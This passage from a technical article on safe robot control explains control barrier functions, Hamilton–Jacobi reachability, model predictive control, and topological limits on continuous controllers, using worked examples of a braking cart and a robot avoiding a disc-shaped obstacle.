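At ten metres and 4 m/s, the margin $h$ is 2 metres. The cart must already brake at 0.75 m/s² or more with $a = 0.5$, and at 0.5 m/s² or more with $a = 1$. With $a = 4$ there is no restriction yet. All three choices are safe in the model. A larger $a$ interferes less often but delays braking, leaving less room for errors the model omits.

The function $\alpha$ cannot be arbitrarily permissive. Konda and colleagues compare $h$ with a quantity $w$ that starts at zero and obeys $\dot w = -\alpha(w)$. If $w$ can never become negative, neither can $h$, and this holds even where $\nabla h$ vanishes. In their example, $\dot h = -3|h|^{2/3}$. The same equation for $w$ has the solution $w = -t^3$, which is negative for all $t > 0$, so this choice of $\alpha$ does not guarantee that $h$ stays nonnegative.

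### Changing an action as little as possible

A barrier function does not pick the action. At most states it leaves a range of safe ones, so a designer can let another controller, $k(x)$, do the task and correct it only when necessary. The correction solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

$$\begin{aligned} u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u}\ & \tfrac12\,\|u - k(x)\|^2 \\ \text{subject to}\ & \nabla h\cdot f(x) + \nabla h \cdot g(x)\,u \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)), \\ & u \in U, \end{aligned}$$

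where $U$ is the set of actions that the motors can deliver. If $k(x)$ already satisfies the constraints, the answer is $k(x)$ itself. Otherwise it is the nearest action that does. The objective is quadratic and the barrier constraint is linear in $u$. With simple limits on the motors this makes a *quadratic program*, which standard software solves quickly, and with one barrier and no motor limits there is an explicit formula.

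For the cart, the quadratic program keeps the desired command unless that command falls below the minimum braking given above. Without it, the weakly damped policy with $k_p = 0.25$ and $k_d = 0.2$, starting from five metres, overshoots 1.1 metres into the wall. With $a = 1$, the program first corrects the command after 2.4 seconds, when the cart is 2.8 metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s. The cart then brakes at no more than about 0.65 m/s², turns back less than ten centimetres from the wall, and settles at the goal.

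The barrier inequality guarantees only that the cart misses the wall, not that it settles. Ames and colleagues bring in the goal by adding a second constraint from a control-Lyapunov function $V$:

$$\dot V \ \le\ -\gamma(V) + \delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is an increasing function that sets how fast $V$ should fall. The program may choose the slack $\delta$ freely but pays a penalty for it, so when the two constraints conflict, convergence gives way and safety does not. The price is that the closed loop can come to rest at a state other than the goal.

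### Where barrier functions come from

For most machines, the distance to the obstacle does not work as $h$, although it is the obvious choice. The cart's distance $p$, for example, changes at rate $v$, which the motor cannot change instantly, so no action satisfies the inequality when $v$ is strongly negative.

An *exponential* control barrier function gets around this by differentiating until the action appears. For the cart, that takes two derivatives, and one such condition is $u \ge -p - 2v$. It keeps $p$ non-negative from any start with $p \ge 0$ and $p + v \ge 0$, provided the motor can deliver the required acceleration. The start at ten metres and 5 m/s satisfies both inequalities, but the condition eventually requires braking at 1.84 m/s². With a limit of 1 m/s², the cart cannot stop before $p = 0$ from that start.

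The method can handle demanding tasks if the motors are strong enough. Ames and colleagues describe simulations of DURUS, a two-legged robot, walking on stepping stones. Its foot has to be on a stone at the end of each step. They turned this requirement into a condition that applies throughout the step by keeping the moving foot inside one circle and outside another, drawn so that the step can only end on the stone.

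A designer can build motor limits into $h$ by choosing an emergency manoeuvre and defining $h(x)$ as the smallest distance to the obstacle that would occur if the machine began the manoeuvre now. If the manoeuvre is full braking, this gives exactly the cart's $h$. Some safe action exists at every state in the set because the manoeuvre is always available. A poor manoeuvre may make the set smaller than necessary. For complex machines, the computer has to simulate the manoeuvre and find the gradient of $h$ numerically. When the equations are polynomials, the designer can use sum-of-squares programming to search for $h$, as for Lyapunov functions.

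Cohen and colleagues observe that researchers have defined many kinds of barrier function but given relatively little attention to constructing them. They recommend starting from a simpler model. A designer might treat a drone as a point whose velocity can be set directly, find a barrier function for that point, and use a Lyapunov function to prove that the real drone follows the safe velocity closely enough. Other researchers train neural networks as barrier functions, but they still have to verify that the trained network satisfies the inequality everywhere.

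### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

All these constructions depend on a good guess, and a poor guess makes the safe set smaller than necessary. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set directly. It treats control as a game between two players (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*). One picks the actions and tries to avoid the forbidden states, and the other picks the disturbances and tries to force the system into them. The second player may respond to the first at every instant, because the guarantee has to cover the worst sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, for the actions chosen.

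Let $\ell(x)$ be the present distance from the forbidden states, which for the cart is $p$. Let $V(x, s)$ be the smallest value that $\ell$ takes over the next $s$ seconds if both players do their best. The computer starts from $V(x, 0) = \ell(x)$ and extends the horizon one short time step $\Delta$ at a time:

$$V(x, s + \Delta) = \min\Big\{\, \ell(x),\ \max_u \min_d V(x', s) \Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ after one step under action $u$ and disturbance $d$. The first term covers a collision now and the second a collision later. As $\Delta$ shrinks, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation:

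$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s} = \min\Big\{0,\ \max_u \min_d\ \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, d)\Big\}.$$

The safe set for a horizon of $s$ seconds consists of the states where $V(x, s) > 0$. If the horizon is too short, the set includes states that lead to a later collision. With no gusts, a cart at ten metres and 5 m/s counts as safe over two seconds, even though it will collide after 2.8 seconds. The designer therefore extends the horizon until the set stops shrinking. The solution also provides a controller, which applies the maximising $u$ near the set's boundary.

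With gusts of up to 0.5 m/s², the long-horizon solution for a cart approaching the wall is $V = p - v^2$. At ten metres, the fastest safe approach is therefore about 3.2 m/s, and the cart can no longer recover from 4 m/s.

Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the standard theorems for deriving the safe set from $V$ omit necessary conditions. One is that the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right, and a state with $V = 0$ is classified as unsafe although the controller can always avoid failure. This error only makes the result too cautious, but because of a second error, in theorems about reaching a target, the calculation certifies a starting state from which the disturbance can keep the system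 away from the target. Hirsch and colleagues do not regard either error as an immediate concern for practitioners.

### The cost of a grid

For most machines there is no formula for $V$, so the computer stores the value of $V$ at each point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per dimension, the cart needs $100^2 = 10{,}000$ points. A system with three state variables needs a million, and one with six needs $100^6 = 10^{12}$. At four bytes per value, the six-dimensional grid takes four terabytes. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is usually modelled with twelve state variables, which would require $10^{24}$ points.

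Faster hardware has sped up the solution of problems with few dimensions. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard three-dimensional problem 112 times a second on one workstation graphics card, and a four-dimensional one 61 times a second. A robot could therefore recompute its safe set as the wind or the obstacles change, whereas earlier systems relied on a set computed in advance. But the four-dimensional grid has only 31 points per axis. With 51 points per axis, each solution takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for many control loops. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", meaning that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

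Offline computation is practical only up to about five or six state variables, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). Results near that limit can be poor. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), the computation for a six-dimensional vehicle model took over 115 hours even on a coarsened grid. The resulting controller crashed before finishing three laps because interpolating between widely spaced grid points was too inaccurate. The stored values were too far from $V$ for the theorem about $V$ to guarantee safety.

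Some larger systems can be split into several smaller problems whose solutions are then combined, provided the equations have a suitable structure. Bansal and colleagues report that researchers used this method to compute exact reachable sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables.

Neural networks can replace the grid. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train approximate value functions for problems with up to 80 dimensions. But an approximation may classify a state as safe when failure from it is unavoidable. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of simulated runs, depending on the setting, and competing learned methods did worse. These are good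 test results, but they are weaker evidence than a proof.

### Model predictive control

A controller that can find one safe plan from its current state does not need the safe set for every state. *Model predictive control* computes such a plan over a limited horizon, carries out the first part, measures the new state and plans again.

A planner with a limited horizon can miss an unavoidable crash. Suppose a vehicle is ten metres from a wall, moving at 5 m/s, and its controller plans two seconds ahead. Even if it brakes fully, after two seconds it will be two metres from the wall, still moving at 3 m/s and needing 4.5 metres to stop. The plan breaks no rule because the crash comes just after it ends.

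Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe the standard remedy, which has three parts:

- a *terminal set*, in which every plan must end;
- a *terminal controller*, which could keep the system in that set for ever without breaking a constraint;
- a *terminal cost*, which is at least as large as the cost that the terminal controller would go on to incur.

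The cart's Lyapunov function supplies all three. With $e = p - 1$, the policy $u = -e - v$ makes $V = \tfrac32 e^2 + ev + v^2$ fall at rate $e^2 + v^2$. Inside the set $V \le 5/6$ it never commands more than 1 m/s², and the cart stays at least 18 centimetres from the wall. The planner then solves

$$\begin{aligned} \min_{u(\cdot)}\ & \int_0^T \left(e^2 + v^2 + u^2\right) d\tau + 3V\big(x(T)\big) \\ \text{subject to}\ & \dot p = v,\quad \dot v = u,\quad |u| \le 1,\quad p \ge 0, \\ & V\big(x(T)\big) \le 5/6, \end{aligned}$$

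starting from the measured state. The factor 3 is large enough because $u^2 = (e + v)^2 \le 2(e^2 + v^2)$, so under the terminal controller $3V$ falls at least as fast as cost accrues.

Suppose the planner has found a plan lasting $T$ seconds, and the cart follows it for $\delta$ seconds before planning again. Without disturbances, the cart is exactly where the plan predicted. The planner can then form a new plan without any optimisation by keeping the remaining $T - \delta$ seconds of the old plan and adding $\delta$ seconds of the terminal controller. This new plan meets every constraint, because the old part was already checked and the added part starts and ends in the terminal set, where the terminal controller respects the motor limit and the wall. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too. This property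 is called *recursive feasibility*, and it ensures that the cart never hits the wall.

*SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies the same argument to a quadrotor, with a terminal controller derived by linearising the quadrotor's dynamics about its equilibrium. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that feasibility alone does not bring the system to its goal.

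Convergence follows from comparing costs. Let $J^*$ be the cost of the best plan. The shifted plan no longer includes the cost of the first $\delta$ seconds, which the cart has already paid. It adds $\delta$ seconds of running cost at the end, but the terminal cost falls by at least that amount. The best new plan costs no more than the shifted one, so

$$J^*(\text{next}) \ \le\ J^*(\text{now}) - \int_0^\delta \left(e^2 + v^2 + u^2\right) d\tau.$$

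Thus $J^*$ falls at every step until the cart reaches its goal, much as a Lyapunov function does. Since $J^*$ cannot drop below zero, the costs over all steps add up to at most the initial $J^*$. If the cart kept returning to states far from the goal, this sum would grow without limit, because the cart needs time to move away and back. So the cart converges to $e = v = 0$. The optimiser doesn't have to be perfect for this to hold; it only needs to start from the shifted plan and never accept one with a higher cost.

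The guarantee covers only states from which a first plan exists. With $T = 6$ seconds, a cart at rest ten metres from the wall can accelerate for three seconds and brake for three, covering exactly the nine metres to its goal. With $T = 4$ seconds, the cart cannot reach the terminal set in time, so no plan exists even though the cart is in no danger.

The shifted plan also depends on the constraints staying the same. Benders and colleagues warn that a moving obstacle may block the rest of the old plan. The planner may well find another route, but the proof no longer guarantees that one exists. To restore the guarantee, a designer has to assume something about the obstacles, for instance that each will stay within a known region. A gust causes a similar problem by moving the cart off the planned path. Robust planners use tighter constraints than the real ones to leave room for a bounded error.

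### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the designer supplies | What it proves in the model | Size of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with a quadratic program | A function $h$ that satisfies the inequality within the motor limits | The system never leaves the set $h \ge 0$ | The program is small, but finding $h$ is hard; simplified models extend it to drones and legged robots (Cohen and colleagues) |
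| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid | Disturbance bounds and a fine enough grid | The largest safe set and a safe action at its boundary, up to numerical error | Four state variables at 61 solutions a second (Weekly and Bayen); about five or six offline |
| Model predictive control with terminal conditions | A terminal set, controller and cost, and a solver that finishes in time | Constraints hold and the state converges, from any state with a first plan | Quadrotors (*SDC-Based Model Predictive Control*) |

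A barrier function requires most of its computation before the machine runs and little at each step afterwards. Model predictive control solves a larger optimisation problem at every step, but it follows one path at a time, so its computation does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) covers a version for the whole body of a walking humanoid robot, which has far too many state variables for any grid. The convergence and safety proof applies to such a robot only if someone has also found a valid terminal set for it.

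Designers often combine the methods. A value function computed on a grid can serve as a barrier function or define the terminal set of a planner. For the cart without gusts, the long-horizon value function and the emergency-braking barrier are the same function. For a larger machine, a designer might compute the value function for a simplified model with three or four state variables, but must then prove how closely the full machine follows that model.

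## Can one controller be safe everywhere and certain to arrive?

The cart's safe set has no holes, so its shape doesn't prevent one continuous policy from both keeping the cart off the wall and bringing it to its goal. But if an obstacle stands in open space with room to pass on every side, no continuous policy can be safe and also reach the goal from every start, even with a perfect model and unlimited motor power.

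Sontag illustrates this with a dog trying to reach a stationary cat on the other side of a rectangular obstacle. The dog chooses its direction from its current position alone and has to run round the obstacle on the left or on the right. It goes left from some positions and right from others, so somewhere two neighbouring positions need opposite choices. A continuous policy can't make that switch because it gives nearly equal commands at neighbouring positions.

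### A loop around the obstacle

Suppose, for contradiction, that a continuous policy brings the dog safely to the cat from everywhere. We can choose a closed loop of starting points around the obstacle and follow them all at the same time. Because the policy is continuous, nearby points stay close together for a while, so the moving points always form a closed loop. The loop cannot stop surrounding the obstacle without crossing it, and no point ever enters the obstacle, so the loop must always surround it. But every point also converges to the cat, and after some finite time the whole loop lies inside a small circle around the cat that does not contain the obstacle. This is a contradiction, so any continuous policy must fail from at least one starting point.

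The region of attraction of an asymptotically stable state must be diffeomorphic to Euclidean space, a general result that Sontag credits to Milnor. This means that the region can be smoothly stretched and bent, without tearing or gluing, into the whole of ordinary space. No such deformation exists for a plane with a disc cut out.

The theorem doesn't determine how many starts fail. Removing one line, running from the obstacle out to infinity, leaves the rest of the free plane with the right shape, so a continuous policy may succeed from all starts except those on that line.

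### Brockett's condition

No continuous feedback law can stabilize Sontag's shopping cart at a goal, even with no obstacle nearby. Sontag attributes this to "virtual obstacles" in the equations of motion, which prevent the cart from moving sideways at any instant.

Roger Brockett published a test for such cases in 1983. The idea is easiest to see for a machine with a single position $x$ and its goal at zero. A stabilising policy must move the machine right when it is left of the goal, and left when it is right of it. The velocity is positive on one side and negative on the other, so if it varies continuously it takes every small value in between. Brockett proved a version for any number of dimensions. If a continuous policy with a single path from each start makes a state asymptotically stable, then

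$$\text{for every small enough vector } z \text{ there are a state } x \text{ and an action } u \text{ with } f(x,u) = z.$$

No policy appears in this condition, so a machine that fails it has no continuous stabilising policy at all. A change of variables turns the shopping cart into Brockett's own example, the *nonholonomic integrator*:

$$\dot x = u, \qquad \dot y = v, \qquad \dot z = yu - xv.$$

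The machine would need $u = v = 0$ to move in the $z$ direction alone, but then $\dot z = 0$ as well, so it fails the test. It can still reach any value of $z$ by manoeuvring. If $(x, y)$ goes once clockwise round a loop of area $A$, $x$ and $y$ return to their starting values and $z$ rises by $2A$.

Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021) write in *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* that, before Brockett's paper, researchers often conjectured that a machine able to reach all nearby states must have a stabilising policy. The nonholonomic integrator is a counterexample. Brockett's condition is only necessary, so a machine can satisfy it and still have no stabilising policy.

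Commands that depend on time as well as state avoid this particular obstruction. Sontag reports that Jean-Michel Coron proved a general result of this kind for machines that stand still when their motors are off. With such commands, the shopping cart can park by repeated small manoeuvres, as drivers do.

### The same test for safe sets

Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's condition from single states to larger sets, and from stability to safety. In their example, a two-wheeled robot films an experiment with a fixed camera. It must keep the experiment within 90 degrees of the camera's line of sight, stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from it, and avoid one or more obstacles. They proved that no continuous policy based only on the current state can do this strictly, meaning that the robot moves into the interior of the safe set from every point on its boundary.

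The proof uses the *Euler characteristic*, a whole number that depends on a set's holes. For a connected flat region, it is one minus the number of holes. If a bounded set has a nonzero Euler characteristic, any continuous velocity field that points inwards everywhere on the boundary must be zero somewhere inside. The filming robot's safe set has Euler characteristic $-n$, where $n$ is the number of obstacles. If a suitable policy existed, we could subtract a tiny sideways velocity from the robot's motion everywhere, and the resulting field would still point inwards at the boundary. That field would be zero at some state, where the robot's actual velocity would equal the sideways velocity we subtracted. The robot's wheels cannot produce that velocity, so the policy cannot exist.

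A continuous policy can keep a robot in its safe set, for example by never moving it. The word "strictly" means that the theorem rules out only continuous policies that also bring the robot back from the edge. Designers want this property because a small disturbance at the edge would otherwise push the robot out.

*Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) derives similar conditions by a more elementary route and includes the non-strict case. In one example, a point in the plane obeys $\dot x = x + u$ and must stay in the unit disc, and the push $u$ must have length exactly one. The function $h = 1 - \|x\|^2$ satisfies the definition of a control barrier function, because a push towards the centre is always available. On the edge, the drift carries the point outwards at speed one, so a push straight towards the centre is the only safe one.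 A continuous safe policy would therefore need a push of length one at every point of the disc, directed at the centre all along the edge. No such policy exists, because pushes that vary continuously and point at the centre all along the edge must be zero somewhere inside. If gentler pushes were allowed, $u = -x$ would be a continuous safe policy.

So a valid barrier function may have no continuous controller that satisfies its inequality. The theorems in both papers require a nonzero Euler characteristic, so they don't cover a bounded flat region with exactly one hole. The loop argument still applies there, but it concerns arrival as well as safety.

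### A robot that stops behind a disc

A safety filter gives a practical example of failure. A point robot controls its velocity directly, $\dot x = u$, with distances in metres. Its goal is the origin, and it must not enter the disc of radius 1 centred at $c = (3, 0)$. The desired velocity is $-x$, which points straight towards the goal. A quadratic program finds the velocity closest to this that satisfies the barrier inequality for $h = \|x - c\|^2 - 1$ with $\alpha(h) = h$.

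The robot starts at $(6, 0)$, with the disc directly between it and the goal. The desired velocity is 6 m/s towards the goal, and the filter cuts it to 1.33 m/s. The setup is symmetric about the horizontal axis, so the robot never gets a sideways command. As it approaches the disc, $h$ shrinks as $8e^{-t}$. After five seconds the robot is 2.7 centimetres from $(4, 0)$, the nearest point of the disc, and it keeps creeping towards that point for ever, so it never reaches the goal.

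If the robot starts one millimetre off the axis, the filter still changes only the component of velocity towards or away from the disc's centre. The sideways component is still $3\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the robot's angle from the axis as seen from that centre. This component is tiny at first but grows roughly exponentially, so the robot slides round the disc, leaves the edge after about 4.4 seconds and drives to the goal. Starting ten times closer to the axis delays this by less than a second.

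The point $(4, 0)$ is a *saddle*, a rest point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. In this example the robot ends there only if it starts on the axis behind the disc, and a randomly chosen start has zero probability of lying on that part of the axis. Arrival is harder to guarantee when there are disturbances. At the disc's edge, one millimetre off the axis, the robot slides sideways at only 3 millimetres a second, so a steady push of that size in the opposite direction would hold it there indefinitely.

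Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show where such points occur for filters in general. For this robot their condition is

$$h(x) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad k(x) = \delta\,\nabla h(x) \ \text{ for some } \delta < 0,$$

where $k$ is the desired velocity. The robot must be on the obstacle's edge with the desired velocity pointing straight into it. At $(4,0)$ the velocity $(-4, 0)$ is $-2$ times the gradient $(2, 0)$, so the condition holds. At $(2, 0)$, on the near side of the disc, $\delta$ would be $+1$, so the robot drives away. Neither the choice of $\alpha$ nor a different barrier function for the same disc moves the stuck point.

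### Rest points that attract whole regions

With a differently shaped Lyapunov function, the stuck point can catch far more than a line of starts. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied the program that combines a barrier constraint with a relaxed Lyapunov constraint. Their robot also has directly controllable velocity and its goal at the origin. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at $(0, 3)$, and the Lyapunov function is

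$$V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2.$$

Robots that start above the disc come to rest on top of it, at $(0, 4.5)$. A robot that starts at $(4, 4)$, well away from the disc, also comes to rest there.

In the plane, the stability condition given by Reis and colleagues compares two curvatures. The stuck point is stable if the level curve of $V$ through it bends more sharply than the obstacle's edge. Here it is stable, because the level curve has curvature $6/4.5 = 1.33$ and the disc has $1/1.5 = 0.67$. In the earlier example, $(4,0)$ was a saddle because the level curve was a circle of radius 4, with curvature 0.25, while the disc had curvature 1. In this example $V$ penalises sideways error six times as heavily as vertical error, so to get round the disc from the top, the robot would first have to increase $V$ from 10.1 to 12.2, and the program steers it back.

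The same disc has two more rest points, both saddles, at about $(\pm 1.37, 3.6)$. The total of three fits a counting theorem by Mestres and colleagues for safety filters in the plane. If there is one bounded obstacle and each undesired rest point is either a saddle or asymptotically stable, the number $k$ of such points is odd and $(k+1)/2$ of them are saddles, so tuning can't remove them all. Replacing $V$ with the round bowl $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ leaves only one, a saddle.

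Some traps do not come from topology. Mestres and colleagues found stable undesired rest points in a convex safe set, which has no hole, even for a machine with full control of its motion. They also found failures in which the machine never stops. In three dimensions, a filter can leave one path circling forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle. For any linear machine with fewer independent inputs than state variables, there is a safe set in which some starting states lead to motion that grows without bound under every controller that keeps the machine safe.

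Later work has concentrated on removing the stable traps, the avoidable part of the problem. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, define a Lyapunov function $V$ as compatible with the barriers if the program has no stable rest point except the goal. For linear machines and quadratic functions, they compute a compatible function from an incompatible one and change the shape of $V$ as the robot moves. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, extend the analysis to rest points at corners where several barriers meet. They write that guaranteeing both safety and convergence is still an open problem.

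Another group of researchers tried to merge the Lyapunov and barrier functions into one function that would prove both safety and convergence from every starting state. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (Matias and Silvestre, 2025) cites a later proof that no such function exists when the forbidden set is bounded.

### Navigation functions

If a continuous policy must fail somewhere, a designer can make it fail only at saddles. Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek's *navigation functions* do this. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro, 2016) defines one as a smooth function $\varphi$ on the free space, with values between 0 and 1. It has a single minimum, at the goal, and equals 1 on the outer boundary and the edge of every obstacle. Its critical points must all be nondegenerate,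 which rules out flat stretches. The robot moves downhill, with velocity $-\nabla\varphi$.

A robot that starts in the free space never reaches an obstacle, because $\varphi$ decreases along every path and is highest on the boundary of the free space. Each path ends at a point where the gradient of $\varphi$ is zero. The goal is the only minimum, and the starting points that lead to saddles or maxima have zero total area, so the robot reaches the goal from almost every start.

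The standard construction is

$$\varphi_k(x) = \frac{f_0(x)}{\left(f_0(x)^k + \beta(x)\right)^{1/k}},$$

where $f_0$ is zero at the goal and grows away from it, such as squared distance, and $\beta$ is a product of functions that are each zero on one edge. At the goal $f_0 = 0$, so $\varphi_k = 0$. On an edge $\beta = 0$, so $\varphi_k = 1$. The difficulty is to make sure that there are no other minima. For round obstacles and squared distance, a large enough $k$ suffices. Paternain and colleagues proved this for more general shapes if the obstacles are not too flat and $f_0$ is not too elongated, or if the goal is far from every obstacle relative to the obstacle's size. Flat obstacles and elongated bowls are also what made the filter's rest point stable.

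The original method needs a map of the whole space. *A Smooth Penalty-Based Feedback Law for Reactive Obstacle Avoidance with Convergence Guarantees* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) describes a control law that needs only the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. The law gradually removes the part of the desired velocity that points into the obstacle as the robot gets closer. The robot is always safe, and it arrives from almost every start if the obstacle's edge curves more sharply than the level sets of the potential. In three dimensions, the obstacle's surface needs to curve more sharply in only one direction, because one escape direction makes a rest point unstable.

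The basic proofs for both methods assume that the controller sets the robot's velocity directly. Matias and Silvestre add that navigation functions are hard to tune and can produce oscillating or overly cautious paths.

### Committing to a side

To reach the goal from every start, the controller has to choose a side of the disc. The simplest way is a discontinuous rule, such as "pass above the disc if the measured height is zero or more, and below it otherwise". With perfect sensors this works even on the axis. With a sensor error of one millimetre, a robot within a millimetre of the axis may measure its height with the wrong sign and steer back across the axis. An unlucky series of errors can keep it near the axis until it is up against the disc.

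Memory cures the dithering. Wang and Tayebi (2024), in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance*, first recall that with round obstacles each obstacle brings at least one saddle, so arrival from almost every start is the best that a continuous, time-independent policy can achieve. Their *hybrid* controller has an extra variable $\theta$ that can jump. In the dog's case it could record "left" or "right". A Lyapunov function $V(x, \theta)$ depends on the recorded choice, and the controller changes the choice only when

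$$V(x,\theta) - \min_{\bar\theta} V(x,\bar\theta) \ \ge\ \delta,$$

that is, when another choice is better by at least a fixed margin $\delta > 0$. Between jumps $V$ never rises, and each jump lowers it by at least $\delta$, so there can be at most $V(0)/\delta$ jumps, where $V(0)$ is the starting value. The designer arranges the functions so that at every undesired rest point some other choice is better by more than $\delta$. The robot then always switches before it can settle there, and a sensor error too small to bridge the margin does not make it switch back.

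This makes the design more complicated, because the designer has to construct functions with this property. Wang and Tayebi apply theirs to a robot with directly controllable velocity. Matias and Silvestre instead enclose the obstacle in a polygon, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and let the robot use only the half-space beyond one side at a time. A half-space has no hole, so an ordinary continuous law can bring the robot to an intermediate target in it, and the controller then moves on to the next side. They extend this to higher-order machines by backstepping. The robot can no longer use any free space inside the polygon.

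A planner also makes a discontinuous choice. It compares a path on the left with one on the right and takes the one with the lower value of the objective it minimises, so its command jumps where the two values are equal. The convergence proof for model predictive control does not assume a continuous policy, so the loop argument does not contradict it. An optimiser that starts each step from the remainder of its old plan also has a form of memory, because it changes sides only if that lowers the objective. The drawback is the computation required. Matias and Silvestre explain that elliptical obstacles make the optimisation problem nonconvex, and polygonal ones require the solver to make yes-or-no choices as well as numerical ones.

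### Motion policies and geometric fabrics

Robot arms often use controllers assembled from simple behaviours. In the *Riemannian motion policies* that Nathan Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2018, each behaviour, such as reaching a target or avoiding an obstacle, supplies a desired acceleration $a_i$ and a matrix $M_i$ that sets how much it matters in each direction. For a point robot the combined acceleration is a weighted average:

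$$a = \Big(\sum_i M_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i M_i\, a_i.$$

An obstacle's matrix can be large towards the obstacle and almost zero sideways, so that it hardly disturbs a robot moving past.

RMPflow, a later version, has a stability theorem. It restricts the behaviours to forms that have an energy and damping, so the total energy never rises. The robot then comes to rest at a state where the gradient of the combined potential is zero. The goal may be such a state, but so is every saddle and every other local minimum. In the disc example, behaviours that are symmetric about the axis produce no sideways acceleration on it, so a robot released at rest at $(6, 0)$ never leaves the axis.

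In *geometric fabrics*, from the same line of research, the avoidance terms grow with the square of the speed. They vanish when the robot is at rest, so they cannot hold it still where the goal's potential still pulls on it. Under the convergence result, a damped robot pulled by that potential settles at a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum under the constraints, but that point need not be the goal. The point $(4, 0)$ meets those conditions because, to first order, no permitted movement from there brings the robot nearer to the origin. In both theories, "stable" means that the robot settles somewhere. Proving that it reaches the goal also requires showing that it cannot settle anywhere else.

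### Why training cannot remove the limit

The loop argument doesn't depend on how the policy was obtained. A neural network with the usual activation functions computes a continuous function of its input, so if it maps the robot's position to a velocity, it must fail from at least one starting position around an isolated obstacle. More data or a larger network can make the switch between passing left and passing right sharper and the set of failing starting positions thinner, but cannot eliminate that set.

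Adding a clock or a memory is not enough. Suppose a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, always begins with the same state and updates it continuously. The robot's position at any later time is still a continuous function of where it started, so the loop of starts stays a loop and the contradiction returns. So although a clock helps the shopping cart park, it does not help the dog. A deterministic controller needs a discontinuity somewhere, as when a network selects one of several manoeuvres. Random commands can also work, because noise eventually pushes a robot off a saddle, but arrival is then guaranteed at best with probability one.

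A designer who wants to keep a continuous policy can instead weaken the guarantee by leaving the problematic starting states out of $X_0$. In the disc example, suppose gusts can push the robot sideways at up to 0.1 m/s. At two degrees from the axis, measured from the disc's centre, the robot already moves away from the axis slightly faster than that. If $X_0$ excludes the wedge within two degrees of the axis behind the disc, gusts of this strength cannot trap the robot behind the disc.

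## What do the proofs assume, and how have they failed in practice?

When a designer excludes awkward starting states from $X_0$, the exclusion is explicit. Other assumptions are easier to overlook because they are built into the model. A proof assumes that the equations of motion, motor limits, and obstacle map are correct, that disturbances stay within their bound, that the state is measured accurately, and that the implementation matches the mathematics.

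In the model, the cart near the wall can stop from 4 m/s within 8 metres, so a controller that brakes fully from that distance is safe. The table shows how much each assumption matters by changing one at a time.

| The proof assumes | In reality | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes respond instantly | Braking builds up with a time constant of 0.2 s | 8.8 m |
| Nothing pushes the cart | A slope pushes it towards the wall at 0.05 m/s² | 8.4 m |
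| The motor can brake at 1 m/s² | It manages 0.8 m/s² | 10 m |
| The speed reading is correct | The sensor reads 3.6 m/s | 8 m, but the controller waits until 6.5 m |
| The map is correct | The wall is half a metre nearer | 8.5 m on the map |
| The controller reacts at once | It checks the state ten times a second | Up to 8.4 m |

The five errors other than the misread speed together raise the distance to about 12.4 metres. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this cart.

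### Two optimal designs, only one with guaranteed margins

A loop's margins measure how much model error it can tolerate. When a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ travels once round the loop, through the controller and the machine, the complex number $L(i\omega)$ gives the change in its size and timing. Feedback reverses the sign, so if $L = -1$ the wave returns unchanged and sustains itself, which puts the loop on the edge of instability. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the motor's strength can differ from the model before the loop reaches that edge. The *phase margin* is the shift in timing, in degrees, that brings the loop to the same edge, and a delay causes such a shift.

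The linear quadratic regulator has good margins even though its designer never asks for them. With one motor and exact measurements of every state, optimality implies

$$|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega,$$

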